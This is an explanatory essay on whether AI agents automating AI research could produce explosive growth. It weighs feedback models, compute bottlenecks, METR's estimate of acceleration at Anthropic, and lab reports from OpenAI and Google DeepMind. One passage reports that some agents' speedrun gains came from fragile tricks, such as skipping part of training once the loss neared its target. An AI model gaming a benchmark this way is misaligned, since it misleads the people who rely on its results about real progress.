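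Trammell also expects the switch from human researchers to AI agents to raise the ceiling substantially, but only once. New agents can start with the same knowledge and records as existing ones, and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. If these advantages let a laboratory use 100 times as many researchers, and λ = 0.5, research could become up to ten times as fast. The agents' similar ideas and merge conflicts would offset some of this gain. After the switch, the ceiling would rise only as fast as people or agents improved coordination methods.

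How the ceiling grows is an empirical question that researchers have barely studied, according to Trammell, who proposes giving larger and larger populations of agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT train faster, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The results would show how many agents it takes before extra ones mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much that number changes.

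Researchers would also need a long run by a single agent from the same starting point, to distinguish losses caused by working in parallel from the effect of the problem getting harder.

Choosing a starting point is harder. In METR's tests, the best agents improved a recent speedrun record by only 1 to 1.5%, which leaves little room for differences between populations. When METR started agents from an old five-minute record, it found that their training data had included later solutions. Prime Intellect's version of the optimizer track may be a better choice, because its best agent cut the number of training steps by 17% without internet access. A single run would also be expensive, at about $2.6 million if each of 256 agents had METR's maximum budget of $10,000.

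Trammell also suggests searching the speedrun's history for improvements that work independently of each other. Agents could have discovered these at the same time. Improvements that work only when combined with earlier ones probably had to come after them.

### The case for strong acceleration

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models AI research as part of a network in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more agents. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which creates a second feedback loop. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

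In the simple model, even weak links between sectors can matter. With λ = 0.5 and h = 0.6, growth slows if the stock of chips is fixed. But if computing power rises by just 15% each time software efficiency doubles, the growth rate stays constant, and with any larger increase, growth accelerates. A laboratory below the threshold for software alone can therefore be above the threshold for software and hardware together.

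In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. They conclude that this result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. Trammell's objection to the simple model also applies to this condition, because automating a task supplies more labour for it, but the laboratory may not be able to use all that labour at once.

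### Whether experiments hold back the loop

Agents also need GPUs to test their ideas, and a fixed pool of GPUs can run only so many experiments. Epoch AI warns that the simple feedback model overstates the case for explosive growth unless better software greatly reduces the compute these experiments need.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes for simplicity that labour and experiment compute are equally important. The formula is R = L^0.5 · K^0.5, where R is effective effort, L is labour and K is experiment compute. Under this assumption, a hundred times as much labour with the same GPUs produces ten times as much effective effort.

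This assumption can reverse the result of the feedback model. If only L grows with efficiency, the growth rate depends on A^(λ/2 − h) instead of A^(λ − h). With λ = 0.5 and h = 0.4, the exponent falls from 0.1 to −0.15, so growth slows instead of accelerating.

However, better software can also reduce the compute that experiments need. In this example, growth would stay constant if each doubling of efficiency cut the compute needed for a useful experiment by about a third, and it would accelerate if the cut were larger. A more efficient training method directly reduces the compute needed to test a small model. But if researchers have to test ideas on ever larger models to know whether they work, a useful experiment may need almost as much compute as before.

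The two sides also disagree about how far careful thought can replace experiments. Economists describe this with a more general formula,

R = (0.5 · L^ρ + 0.5 · K^ρ)^(1/ρ),

which approaches Cotra's as ρ approaches zero. The more negative ρ is, the harder it is to replace experiments with labour. The table shows how much effective effort rises if labour increases and experiment compute stays the same:

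| | 10 times the labour | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ close to 0 (Cotra's assumption) | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| ρ = −0.2 | 2.8 times | 6 times | 32 times |
| ρ = −1 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |

The first two rows are almost the same at ten times the labour, so early results from a laboratory would hardly distinguish them. They differ completely in how much a very large population of agents could speed up AI research.

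The speedrun offers a hint about ρ. Two leading human contributors, who set 25 records between them, told METR that they had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for all their records. If each record took 24 hours of work, the average for the six that METR asked about, their time was worth about $90,000 at the $150 an hour that METR assumes. GPUs therefore made up roughly 7% of their total cost, while experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost for METR's agents.

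Under Cotra's assumption, the share of spending that goes to experiments should stay the same when labour gets cheaper, because researchers would use correspondingly more labour. A sharp rise in that share suggests that cheaper labour does not easily replace experiments. The comparison exaggerates the rise, though, because METR gave each agent constant access to 32 GPUs and believes the agents used them wastefully.

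OpenAI's experience in August 2026 also suggests that GPUs are scarce. According to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026), new security rules cut the GPUs used for reinforcement learning on its largest models by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly moved about 85% of the freed GPUs to work on other models, so they evidently had many more experiments waiting. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

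### Evidence from the laboratories

The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up a whole laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

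The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

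Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights METR's finding that bottlenecks and sharply diminishing returns seem unlikely to prevent further acceleration. This finding is important to the dispute over compute, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

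If METR's estimate is right, it is evidence against the most pessimistic row of the table above. Cotra calculates that doubling the overall pace requires software progress to be two to three times as fast, because training compute also contributes to progress and its growth has not sped up. With ρ = −1, extra labour alone could at most double effective effort, so experiment compute would also have to have grown unusually fast.

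Critics have proposed other explanations for the change in trend. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also started to improve about twice as fast when the company introduced reasoning models in 2024. Nobody attributed that change to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's change came in late 2025 and may reflect its later adoption of the same training method. This would help explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes other developers. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It thinks AI is now the dominant factor, but its reasons are redacted.

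dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, shows that the scores also fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, combined with a rate of improvement 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one. On this reading, AI may still be speeding up research, but by less than the headline suggests. A jump alone would not fit the data. Mowshowitz adds that a jump looks more plausible with only the public models than with Anthropic's unreleased models included.

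In November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

OpenAI reports that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. However, people intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's November 2026 follow-up, also called *Research acceleration*, estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

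These rates show that agents can take over more of the work, but they don't measure how much this speeds up research. If the number of experiments measured progress, and nothing else had changed, the 124-fold rise in OpenAI's tokens per researcher and the 1.6-fold rise in experiments that Naam reports would imply an exponent of only 0.1. But fewer, better-chosen experiments can produce more progress than many poor ones. OpenAI confirmed in its September report that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but its available compute had also grown significantly, so even the 1.6-fold rise may come more from GPUs than from agents.

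Progress on benchmarks may also overstate progress in research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two estimates of the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, one from benchmark trends and one from companies' internal measurements. The benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The gap for OpenAI widened between June and October. METR limits its estimate for Anthropic to well-specified tasks partly because the estimate relies heavily on benchmarks.

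*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

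However, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI could contribute a great deal without making progress faster than before if it only offsets the growing difficulty of research. The October statement is better evidence on speed because it includes measurements of the trend.

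None of this evidence isolates the effect of the number of agents. During the same months, the laboratories' models improved, their researchers learned to use them, and OpenAI's computing power grew. A laboratory could measure the effect by giving similar research teams the same model and GPUs, and randomly assigning each team a different limit on how many agents it can run at once.

Cotra's analysis suggests that the number of agents alone explains little of the acceleration at Anthropic. Allowing for the growing difficulty of research, Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace now takes about ten times as much labour, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. With λ = 0.5, matching a tenfold gain would take 100 equally able researchers working in parallel for each existing one. OpenAI's ratio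 of 3.1 agent-workdays to one human workday was far below 100, though its use of agents was growing quickly. If Anthropic's ratio was similar, most of its speed-up must have come from how much each agent does in a day rather than how many work in parallel.

### Comparing agents with people per dollar

METR has proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which counts labour, tokens and experiments together. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it makes as much progress on a problem as people would with the same money. The agent is the better investment below that budget, but people are above it because the agent runs out of ideas sooner.

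To apply the method to the NanoGPT speedrun, METR first estimated that each 1% cut in training time took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. It based this on interviews with the two contributors and estimates by a language model. In METR's agent runs, Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speed-up of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which gave them horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. People had put about $250,000 worth of work into the whole contest.

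The result depends heavily on the estimate for people:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizons also count some improvements that people would not want. The contest's maintainer judged that changes that made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's were good enough to accept. Others were fragile tricks, such as skipping part of the training once the loss was almost at the target. METR's measure covers only agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either alone. If agents eventually kept their lead at every budget, the two curves would never cross and there would be no horizon.

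METR tested single agents, but a laboratory could measure the horizon for populations of different sizes. A longer horizon would show that the larger population had found improvements a single agent could not find at any reasonable cost. A population with a shorter horizon could still be a good investment, because the horizon is measured in dollars and would not reflect any time saved.
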